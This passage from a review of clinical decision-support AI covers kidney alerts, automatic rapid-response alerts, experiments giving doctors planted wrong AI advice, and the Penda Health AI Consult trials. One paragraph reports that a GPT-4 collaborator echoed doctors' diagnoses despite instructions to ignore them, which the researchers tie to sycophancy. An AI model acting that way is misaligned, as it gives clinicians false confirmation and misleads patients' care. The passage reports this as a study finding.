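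The Chicago researchers suggest that low adherence may explain their result, since doctors fully followed only 48% of the specialists' recommendations. Pharmacy Times contrasts this with BigpAK-2, an international trial in surgical patients, in which a standard set of kidney-protecting measures reduced moderate and severe kidney injury. But adherence in that trial was only 47%, so low adherence can't be the whole explanation. BigpAK-2 used a biomarker to choose its patients, so it may have picked people whose kidneys the treatment could still protect.

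In the Chicago trial, doctors fully followed 68% of the specialist's recommendations about drugs and fluids in the usual-care group, where they had asked for the consultation, but only 41% in the group where the model had triggered it. People may take advice more seriously when they have asked for it. The patients in the usual-care group may also have been visibly ill by the time someone called, which would make the advice seem more urgent.

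The results are slightly better when all kinds of study are included. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Patients whose doctors received alerts were less likely to have their kidney injury get worse, and they were less exposed to painkillers that can harm the kidneys. But they also had more dialysis and were no less likely to die.

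### Calling the response team automatically

Many hospitals have a rapid response team with critical care skills that comes to the bedside when a ward patient is getting worse. Usually a ward nurse or doctor calls the team, but RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, has software that contacts it directly.

The software, the Epic Deterioration Index, scores each patient's risk of serious decline from 0 to 100, using vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. It updates the score every 15 minutes and messages the response team's phones when a patient reaches about 60. It sends no message if the patient is already receiving intensive care or comfort care, or has triggered a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*).

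Nahass and colleagues (2026) studied 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 of the health system's hospitals. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that 23.1% of them died before the hospitals introduced the alert system and 18.6% afterwards. After adjustment for risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. The response team attended 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

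Pennic writes that the study "proved" the automatic messages reduced deaths, but a before-and-after comparison can't prove that, because it can't separate the software's effect from the effects of everything else that changed over the same period. Kidney alerts show the risk of relying on studies without randomization. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a 2024 trial in China, counts ten earlier non-randomized studies of kidney alerts, seven of which reported better outcomes for patients. The randomized trials did not confirm this. In the Chinese trial itself, which had 2,208 patients, an alert with a set of recommended measures changed patients' care but not their outcomes.

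The raw death rates at RWJBarnabas imply a 24% fall in the odds of death, so the adjustment removed about a quarter of the improvement. Patients after the rollout were apparently somewhat less ill to begin with. This could happen if nurses began recording vital signs more often, because the software would then find more patients whose scores were briefly high but who were never in much danger.

The remaining improvement is also too large for the extra team visits to explain easily. The adjusted result is about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients, and the team saw about 12 more patients per 100. If the extra visits caused the whole improvement, about one in four of them saved a life. But before the rollout, only 23% of high-risk patients died, so the visits would have had to go to the sickest patients and save nearly all of those who would have died. The automatic message may also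 have brought the team sooner to patients it would have seen anyway. Stephen O'Mahony, the senior author, attributed the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm," and the researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the team.

An earlier study of the same score used a stronger design. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) covers 9,938 patients on four wards of one academic hospital, where an alert prompted the nurse and doctor to assess the patient together. The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, comparing patients who scored just above the alert threshold with those who scored just below it. The two groups should be about equally ill, but only the higher-scoring group triggers alerts, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold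 is probably due to the alert. With the alert, patients were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need the response team, move to intensive care or have a cardiac arrest. The result applies only to patients near the threshold, who may benefit more or less than those with very high scores.

That study counted a visit from the response team as a bad outcome, while RWJBarnabas presents more visits as a sign of success. Both can make sense. Ward staff who receive an alert may treat the patient early enough that the team isn't needed, whereas an alert sent to the team is meant to produce more visits. So a hospital can't use the number of team visits to judge an alert without considering who receives it.

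### What an automatic call changes about deference

A nurse who sees a high score has to decide whether it justifies calling the team. She may hesitate because she has seen many false alarms or worries about wasting the team's time. An automatic message reaches the team without her having to decide, so someone else can still look at the patient if she wrongly dismisses the score. According to Becker's Hospital Review, RWJBarnabas chose to alert the response team instead of the patient's own doctor or nurse to avoid delays and reduce the workload of those clinicians.

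An automatic call to a response team resembles a hard stop because ward staff can't dismiss it, but it doesn't block or require any treatment. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit or a minute spent reading a message, whereas the hard stop on warfarin delayed drugs that patients needed. The automatic call makes the team follow the software on whether to check a patient, where a false alarm does little harm, and leaves treatment to their judgement.

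The response team can still decline to respond, and it attended fewer than four in ten high-risk stays even after the rollout. Exceptions built into the software explain some of the unattended stays, and the team presumably judged that other patients did not need a visit. The published results do not show how often it made that judgement or whether it was right. The decision about when to follow an alert has therefore moved to the response team, which could develop alert fatigue too.

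*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes another health system, where nurses working remotely reviewed the records of patients the software flagged as high-risk and then contacted the response team. This review should spare the team some false alarms, but it takes time, and a nurse may dismiss a correct alert.

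Automatic calls could also make ward staff less watchful. A nurse who is worried about a patient with a score of 45 may assume the software will call the team if the problem is serious. This would be an omission error, like those in Skitka's flight simulator. RWJBarnabas has a written guideline that the tool should support clinicians' assessments, not replace them. But its published figures cover only high-risk patients, so they would not show whether nurses had begun to call the team less often for patients with lower scores.

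## Experiments in which doctors receive wrong AI advice

Over-reliance is hard to find in ward records, which rarely show whether the advice was right or what the clinician would have decided without it.

The clinician's decision can also determine whether anyone learns the right answer, which economists call the selective labels problem. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) points out that most chest conditions have no definitive test, and that when one exists, the radiologist's recommendation affects whether the patient gets it. If an AI flags a problem on an X-ray and the radiologist disagrees, the patient may go home without the test that would have shown who was right.

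In these experiments, researchers choose cases with a known answer or ask a panel of experts to agree on one. They can then give wrong advice to randomly chosen doctors. Most of the experiments use vignettes, which are short descriptions of patients, sometimes with scans or photographs.

### Planted errors in three of six cases

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary reference sources. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three vignettes.

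Three reviewers, who did not know which group each doctor was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors who received unchanged AI recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged recommendations and 76.1% of cases with planted errors.

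Those averages include three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the groups did equally well on these, the doctors given planted errors still chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. The errors often misled these doctors, but the doctors did not simply copy the software.

The trial can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped, because every participant had it. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much of the 14-point gap was harm from bad advice and how much was benefit from good advice. If doctors working alone would have scored 73%, the flawed recommendations did no harm on balance, and the gap was the benefit of good advice. If they would have scored 85%, the flawed recommendations caused the whole gap.

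Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter might mislead a doctor just as easily. If so, the trial measured the ordinary effect of bad advice, and "automation bias" is the wrong name for it.

A trial could settle this by giving one group the same wrong recommendations, word for word, and telling them that a colleague wrote them. With a further group that gets no advice, the comparisons would be:

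| Groups compared | What the difference would measure |
|---|---|
| Right AI advice and no advice | Benefit of right advice |
| Wrong AI advice and no advice | Harm from wrong advice |
| Wrong AI advice and the same advice from a colleague | Effect of the advice coming from an AI |

There is a little evidence on whether clinicians treat advice from AI differently from advice from a person. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 experiments and field studies. In two of them, clinicians with negative attitudes to AI accepted advice more often when they believed it came from a person. These clinicians might therefore be more likely to follow wrong advice from a colleague than from software.

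Wrong advice does the patient the same harm whether it comes from an AI or a colleague, but the remedy depends on whether doctors check both equally carefully. If they do, hospitals should teach doctors to check every second opinion, and should judge an AI by whether it is wrong more often than the colleague a doctor would otherwise have asked. If doctors check software less carefully, the software should prompt them to check its advice.

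### Wrong advice compared with no advice

An older experiment, which Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023, did measure how clinicians performed without AI. According to The Hospitalist, the 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

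In the first two vignettes, without AI, clinicians made the right judgement 73% of the time. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. A model that the researchers had made systematically biased lowered it by 11.3 points, mainly because clinicians diagnosed conditions that the patients did not have. Practice or tiredness could have affected the later vignettes, but neither explains why the two models had opposite effects.

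If clinicians gain 2.9 points from the ordinary model and lose 11.3 from the biased one, a tool helps them overall only if it behaves like the biased model for fewer than roughly one patient in five.

Küper and colleagues found a similar result with dermatologists. Their accuracy rose by about 3 points on images where the AI was right and fell by about 7 where it was wrong, so an AI that was wrong 30% of the time would have no net effect. The AI in the study was wrong 21% of the time, and overall accuracy rose slightly. An experiment in which half of the advice is wrong will therefore tend to make AI look harmful, even if doctors would benefit from a tool that makes fewer mistakes.

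Jackson and colleagues found that wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in 9 of 10 studies. This is one of the most consistent results in their review, but it is not surprising, since wrong advice is harmless only if clinicians ignore it or catch every error. The count also doesn't measure how large the harm was. In two studies, experts were less likely than non-experts to follow wrong advice. But experts also followed AI advice in general less often than non-experts in five of the ten studies that examined this, so some of their resistance to errors may be resistance to advice of any kind.

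### Explanations

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations would let clinicians spot bad advice, as many people have hoped. They gave about half of their participants images that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had used. For the biased model, the highlights fell on areas unrelated to the illness, which the researchers expected clinicians to notice. Clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the explanations, compared with 11.3 without them.

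Fok and Weld's argument about checking may explain this. A highlight in the wrong place is a sign that the model has gone wrong, but it doesn't help a clinician decide whether the patient has pneumonia. The clinicians also had to know which parts of the image a sound model would have used, and The Hospitalist notes that people in other roles might have understood the images better.

Later tests of explanations have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and highlights. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. Of the 13 studies of explanations and performance that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, five found an improvement, six found no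 effect, and two found that explanations made performance worse. An explanation gives reasons to accept the AI's answer, which can make a wrong answer more convincing. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

Language models can produce written explanations, which might be easier to check than a highlighted image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or an answer with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in the advice.

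| | Answer only | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working without AI, in points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The last row of the table shows that radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only an answer. This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists identify the AI's errors.

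A more likely explanation is that they received better advice or were more willing to follow correct advice. The reasoning group kept its advantage when the researchers adjusted for whether the AI was correct. It had no significant advantage in cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but that analysis excluded many of the cases in which AI made the most difference.

The format that listed five possible diagnoses had the worst results, even though doctors learn to write such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. When the AI's first choice was wrong, most radiologists gave it as their own answer. The size of this effect is uncertain because the AI put the wrong diagnosis first in only seven cases, and these were not all the same cases it got wrong in the other formats.

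### Displaying how confident the AI is

Another approach is to show doctors how likely the advice is to be right. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies of this. In one, showing the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall but lowered accuracy when the displayed certainty was high. In the other, only experts benefited from explanations of low-certainty advice.

A confidence display can help only if the AI's answers are right more often when shown with higher confidence. In Küper and colleagues' experiment, the displayed confidence varied at random, so it couldn't help the dermatologists judge which answers were more likely to be right.

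Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained doctors six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted serious errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating averaged scores from three other language models of different families. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

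This is the most promising result so far for a design that helps doctors reject wrong advice, and hospitals could build it cheaply. But the doctors saw the traffic light and the general accuracy figure together, so we can't tell from the trial which one helped. The traffic light probably accounted for most of the benefit, because a general accuracy figure doesn't help doctors tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

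The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look better than it would in practice. The researchers inserted them into a model's output, and other models could probably recognize many of them. When a language model makes its own mistake, for instance because a rare disease resembles a common one, the other three may make the same mistake and give it a green light. Doctors who had come to rely on the light would then have less reason to check. A fairer test would use errors the model made itself.

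There is less evidence for teaching doctors about AI than for improving the display. In the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, an educational programme did not change clinicians' trust, and knowing more about AI either had no effect or worsened their decisions. There are few such studies, and their results don't rule out a benefit from longer or more practical training.

### How much weight radiologists give to AI probabilities

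Planted errors draw attention to over-reliance, but doctors can lose as much by rejecting good advice. Küper and colleagues' dermatologists were right about 63% of the time alone and 65% with help from an AI that was right 79% of the time. They would have done much better by copying it. (The scoring exaggerates the gap, because it counted a dermatologist's answer near the middle of the scale as wrong, and the AI never gave one.)

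Agarwal and colleagues studied 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays from 324 patients. The AI gave a probability for each condition. The researchers compared its answers and the radiologists' with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. It used only the X-ray, while the radiologists sometimes also had the patient's history, vital signs and laboratory results.

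Showing the radiologists the AI's probabilities moved their own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy, because losses in some cases cancelled out gains in others. The advice helped when the AI gave a condition a low probability, but it made radiologists worse when the probability was intermediate. It also helped radiologists who were uncertain beforehand and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

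To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues used a formula for how people combine two pieces of evidence. In a simplified form it is

final odds = (AI evidence)<sup>b</sup> × (radiologist's own odds)<sup>d</sup>.

The odds are the chance that the patient has the condition divided by the chance that they don't. The AI evidence is how many times more likely the AI's result is if the condition is present than if it is absent. The weight a doctor gives the AI evidence is b, and the weight they give their own assessment is d. Both equal 1 when the doctor weighs the two sources correctly. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation bias when b is larger than d, and automation neglect when b is smaller.

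Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of fluid on the lung (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI's result is nine times as likely if there is fluid as if there is not. The odds should rise to 9 to 4, or 69%. A radiologist who gives the AI half its proper weight (b = 0.5) multiplies the odds by 3 instead of 9 and ends up at 43%, which is too low but closer to 69% than the original 20% was. Automation neglect alone therefore makes the advice less useful but not harmful.

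The harm comes from a second mistake, which is treating the AI's evidence as independent of the radiologist's own. Both are reading the same X-ray, so the radiologist has already taken part of the AI's evidence into account. Suppose the AI reacted to a faint shadow that the radiologist had already allowed for in the 20%. The AI has then added nothing, and the estimate should stay at 20%. A radiologist who treats the AI's evidence as independent still moves to 43%, even at half weight. In the model that best fitted the experiment, radiologists made both this mistake and the mistake of giving the AI too little weight.

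Urging these radiologists to trust the AI more would make the second mistake worse. They needed to follow its confident predictions more closely and its uncertain ones less. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to do this, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output. A hospital that wants a radiologist to read every scan could adopt part of this idea by hiding the AI's uncertain predictions.

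Ignorance or carelessness does not seem to explain the result. The radiologists had seen figures on the AI's accuracy and 50 examples of its output, and only 16% thought it inaccurate. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. However, the benchmark was the opinion of five specialists, who could be wrong, and the AI was a research model that could not use the patient's history. A model that used the history might deserve more weight, but more of its information would overlap with the radiologist's, so the radiologist could count more of it twice.

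### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

Clinicians in some experiments have accepted far more wrong advice than the dermatologists did. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and 9 doctors to accept or reject 21 AI recommendations each, 11 of which were wrong. The clinicians accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones. They rated the wrong ones as less trustworthy by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, so they seem to have had some doubts about advice they often accepted.

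When the dermatologists were right and the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer only 14% of the time. They were specialists doing a familiar task, whereas most of Choudhury and colleagues' participants were nurses judging diagnoses. But the dermatologists also recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's, while the nurses saw the recommendation with the case and did not have to form an opinion first.

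In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 US doctors work with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, pasted their answer into the system with the case, and could then revise it. The system also compared the two opinions and criticized each diagnosis.

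Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion before answering and 82% when they saw it afterward, a difference that chance could explain. The doctors who answered first had scored 75% before they saw the AI's opinion. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that would most affect a patient, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the other group (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

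In the second-opinion group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after doctors saw the AI's advice. The gains totaled 102 points and the losses 13. No group reviewed the case a second time without AI, so some of the gain may have come from the second look itself.

These results don't show that doctors should see the AI's advice first when it may be wrong. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone averaged 87%, so doctors who saw its answer early usually saw a good one. A wrong answer might do more damage if doctors see it before thinking about the case. A trial to test this would have to vary both when doctors see the advice and whether it is right.

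Going second also changed the AI's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. Everett and colleagues found that the doctor's answer sometimes influenced the AI even when they had told it to disregard that answer. They connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

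A doctor may take such agreement as confirmation, but it is weak evidence if the AI drew on the doctor's list. The barcode match in San Francisco was likewise no evidence that the order was right. A hospital could avoid the problem by having the doctor answer first and hiding that answer from the AI until it has finished its own analysis, though this trial did not test that arrangement.

The trial suggests that how a model works with doctors can matter. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, used the same vignettes with an ordinary chatbot and found no significant improvement, although the chatbot alone did better than the doctors. Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the difference. But 32% of the doctors in the earlier study had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the newer trial, so greater experience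 could explain part of the difference.

### What vignettes leave out

A vignette gives the doctor a finished description of the patient. On a ward, someone has to decide what to ask, what to examine and which tests to order, and wrong advice could interfere with any of these steps. Everett and colleagues add that tidy written cases may favour language models, which have learned from many similar texts.

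Doctors in these experiments can't return to the bedside, and most vignettes allow only limited checking, such as looking something up. On a ward, a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis in the morning may see a blood result that contradicts it in the afternoon, so a wrong answer in a vignette does not always mean that a real patient would have been harmed.

Other omissions could make the experiments look too reassuring. Participants know that researchers are watching them, and they are usually interrupted less than a doctor on a night shift. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, time limits made doctors less accurate when they worked alone, but doctors with AI made up the loss by relying on it more. This helps when the advice is right, but the finding suggests that busy doctors would also be more exposed to the AI's errors.

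How often the AI is wrong also matters. Qazi and colleagues made half of the recommendations wrong for one group. Choudhury and colleagues made more than half wrong for everyone and told participants after each case whether the AI had been right. Doctors who see that many errors may become suspicious. If a tool is wrong once in 50 cases, they may stop looking for mistakes, as many of the students in Skitka's research did. Measuring the effect of such rare errors well would require hundreds of cases per doctor, but most experiments give each doctor fewer than 30.

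Only two of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed clinicians' use of AI over time. None gave clinicians feedback on their performance to see whether they learned when to follow the AI's advice.

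## A language model that checks clinicians' notes in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model to check clinicians' notes during the visit. These are primary care clinics, so their results may not hold on a hospital ward. But the alert design, in which the software checks every visit and interrupts the clinician only when it finds a serious problem, might also work in hospitals. Unlike in the experiments with planted errors, the patients were real and any mistakes in the advice came from the model itself.

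Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda first gave these clinicians software with fixed rules for some common conditions. Within a year, while other quality efforts were also under way, adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%. But the rules covered too few conditions, and clinicians still made many errors in diagnosis and treatment.

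### When clinicians had to ask for advice

Penda introduced its language model tool, AI Consult, in February 2024. At first it gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* found that clinicians used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months, and that use rose from 4% to 47%. Korom told TIME that clinicians didn't always have time to read the advice and often felt they didn't need it.

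A clinician who is confident but wrong has no reason to press the button, so a voluntary tool can miss the errors that most need catching. The evaluation also raises this problem and recommends looking for alternatives to tools that clinicians must choose to open.

Clinicians who opened the tool did not always use it well. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had doctors review 1,469 records from July to September 2024. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of them. The tool made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 cases (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 cases, a risk in the clinician's first draft was gone from the final version, which is fewer than two cases for each harmful recommendation that appeared in the final notes.

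The reviewers also judged that the tool's guidance matched local guidelines in all but 14 records. At least 101 of the harmful recommendations must therefore have been in records where the guidance matched, so advice that followed the guidelines was not always safe.

Penda's own staff had earlier audited 99 pieces of advice and rated none unsafe. At the later review's rate, they would have found about eight. The two groups probably judged harm by different standards.

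### Green, yellow and red

The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically. When a clinician finishes a key part of the record, such as the clinical notes, the diagnosis or the drug orders, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

Green means no concerns and appears as a check mark. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety problem and appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can still leave the plan unchanged, so red is an interruptive alert but not a hard stop. The colours resemble the severity tiers in drug warnings, except that the model chooses the colour for each patient instead of looking it up in a table.

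In an example from OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. The software flagged the anaemia, which the clinician could quickly confirm because the result was already in the record. The clinician then added "iron deficiency anemia" to the diagnoses. This seems to go beyond the alert, which had listed iron deficiency only as a possible cause and suggested further tests.

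The threshold for a red alert is set mostly by instructions and examples in the prompt, rather than by a number as in a sepsis model. Penda adjusted the prompt after testing. Missing vital signs still trigger a red alert, but Penda made the software more lenient about gaps in the patient's history, because filling every gap would have changed clinicians' work too much.

The timing of the check also mattered. Penda first ran it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. In another early version, when a clinician acknowledged a red alert, the system ran a new check on the half-written note, which could produce a series of inappropriate pop-ups.

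### Error rates with and without the tool

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in 15 clinics. For the rest, the software ran in silent mode. The study compared 39,579 visits, 20,589 of them with the tool. (The published total of 39,849 seems to come from swapping two digits in the first group's count.)

A panel of 108 doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The main results cover March and April, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates below are calculated from Korom and colleagues' figures for the relative reductions and the number of visits per error avoided.

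| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

Even with the tool, the raters found a meaningful treatment error in about half of the visits, but two doctors rating the same visit often disagreed about whether there was an error. Their agreement (kappa) was between 0.22 and 0.29, compared with at least 0.79 in the reviews of drug warning overrides.

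A bigger problem is that the raters saw only the written record. The tool encouraged clinicians to write more, and fuller notes can make the same care look better. By the end of the study, their notes had a median of 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. When language models rather than doctors rated the visits, they found a larger reduction in treatment errors, of 19% to 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because a language model had also been checking the notes as clinicians wrote them.

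Patients did not clearly benefit. When Penda phoned eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Visits took longer with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and chose the doctors who rated the visits. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI, and most of the others worked for Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings reduce the risk of bias, but both organizations had an interest in a good result.

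### Unresolved red alerts and coaching

Penda measured clinicians' responses with a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one part of the record was red when last checked. If a clinician fixed the problem, the software checked again and would probably return yellow or green. The rate therefore reflects what clinicians did after seeing an alert, rather than whether they acknowledged it.

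At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, although only one group could see the alerts. OpenAI says clinicians often ignored red alerts because they didn't realize how important the alerts were. The software was also slow when many clinicians used it at once, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.

In March, Penda began actively promoting the tool. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained it and coached others, and managers showed clinicians how their left-in-red rates compared with their peers'. Penda also praised the clinicians and clinics that used the tool well. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the other group.

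The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards. Coaching may have caused much of this improvement, but Penda also fixed the software's delays during the first month. Both estimates are imprecise, so chance could also explain some of the difference.

Like an override rate, the left-in-red rate includes alerts that the clinician was right to reject. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Ranking clinicians by this rate encourages them to clear red alerts whether or not the alerts are right.

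The panel's ratings give some idea of how much attention each colour deserved:

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnosis error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

Errors were more common when the alert was more severe, so the colours were informative. But a clinician should not take green as approval, since a third of the treatments left in green still had a meaningful error. The colour was no guide to errors in the choice of tests, where the error rate was about 30% for all three colours.

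Ignoring a correct alert can seriously harm a patient. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the software issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The visit took place early in the rollout, when alerts did not always appear, and Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician saw these.

### Why red alerts became less common

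In the AI group, the share of visits that started with a red result fell from 45% to 35% over the study. It stayed at 45% to 50% among clinicians who could not see the alerts, so a change in the patients is unlikely to explain the fall. Korom and colleagues infer that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before the software pointed them out.

An early alert about the history could also improve the treatment plan in the same visit, which would reduce later red alerts even if clinicians learned nothing lasting. But the fall also appeared in the checks of the history alone, which this explanation accounts for less well.

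Clinicians may instead have learned what to write to avoid a pop-up. Some of these changes would be useful, such as always recording vital signs, and some would just be paperwork. The study could have shown whether the clinicians' care had improved by switching the tool off for experienced users and having doctors examine the same patients, but it didn't do this.

### The randomized trial of patient outcomes

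A trial designed to measure patient outcomes appeared on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the three-colour version. They counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with the same problem, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

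Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for example, had 90 patients in the AI group and 585 in the other.

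So far, the tool has no proven benefit for patients, although it may have a small one. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures. The results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network and with a new random assignment, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably already used the tool for weeks. Anything they had learned from it would make the groups more alike. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool, so its conditions were closer to ordinary use than those of the coached rollout.

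Some benefits may also take longer than 14 days to appear. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer named Njeri who credits AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect. If she had missed it and the child had seemed well for two weeks, the trial might have counted the visit as a success.

For the trial, six Kenyan family doctors also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases.

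By this measure, under-reliance was the main problem. The reviewers objected to at least 521 of the 805 cases in which clinicians followed the advice partly or not at all. That minimum assumes they also objected to all 195 cases in which clinicians followed it fully. Unlike many hospital drug warnings, these alerts were mostly right, but clinicians didn't follow them completely.

The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis, so this result is more independent than the 2025 study's.

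### When the reviewer has also seen the patient

NIHR Birmingham BRC says in its headline that the tool improved clinicians' decisions. That claim rests mainly on expert ratings of 2,000 records, in which the odds of an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan were over 70% higher with the tool. But among patients with a fever, 76% in the AI group received antibiotics, compared with 79% in the other group, and there was no clear difference in how often antibiotic use was correct.

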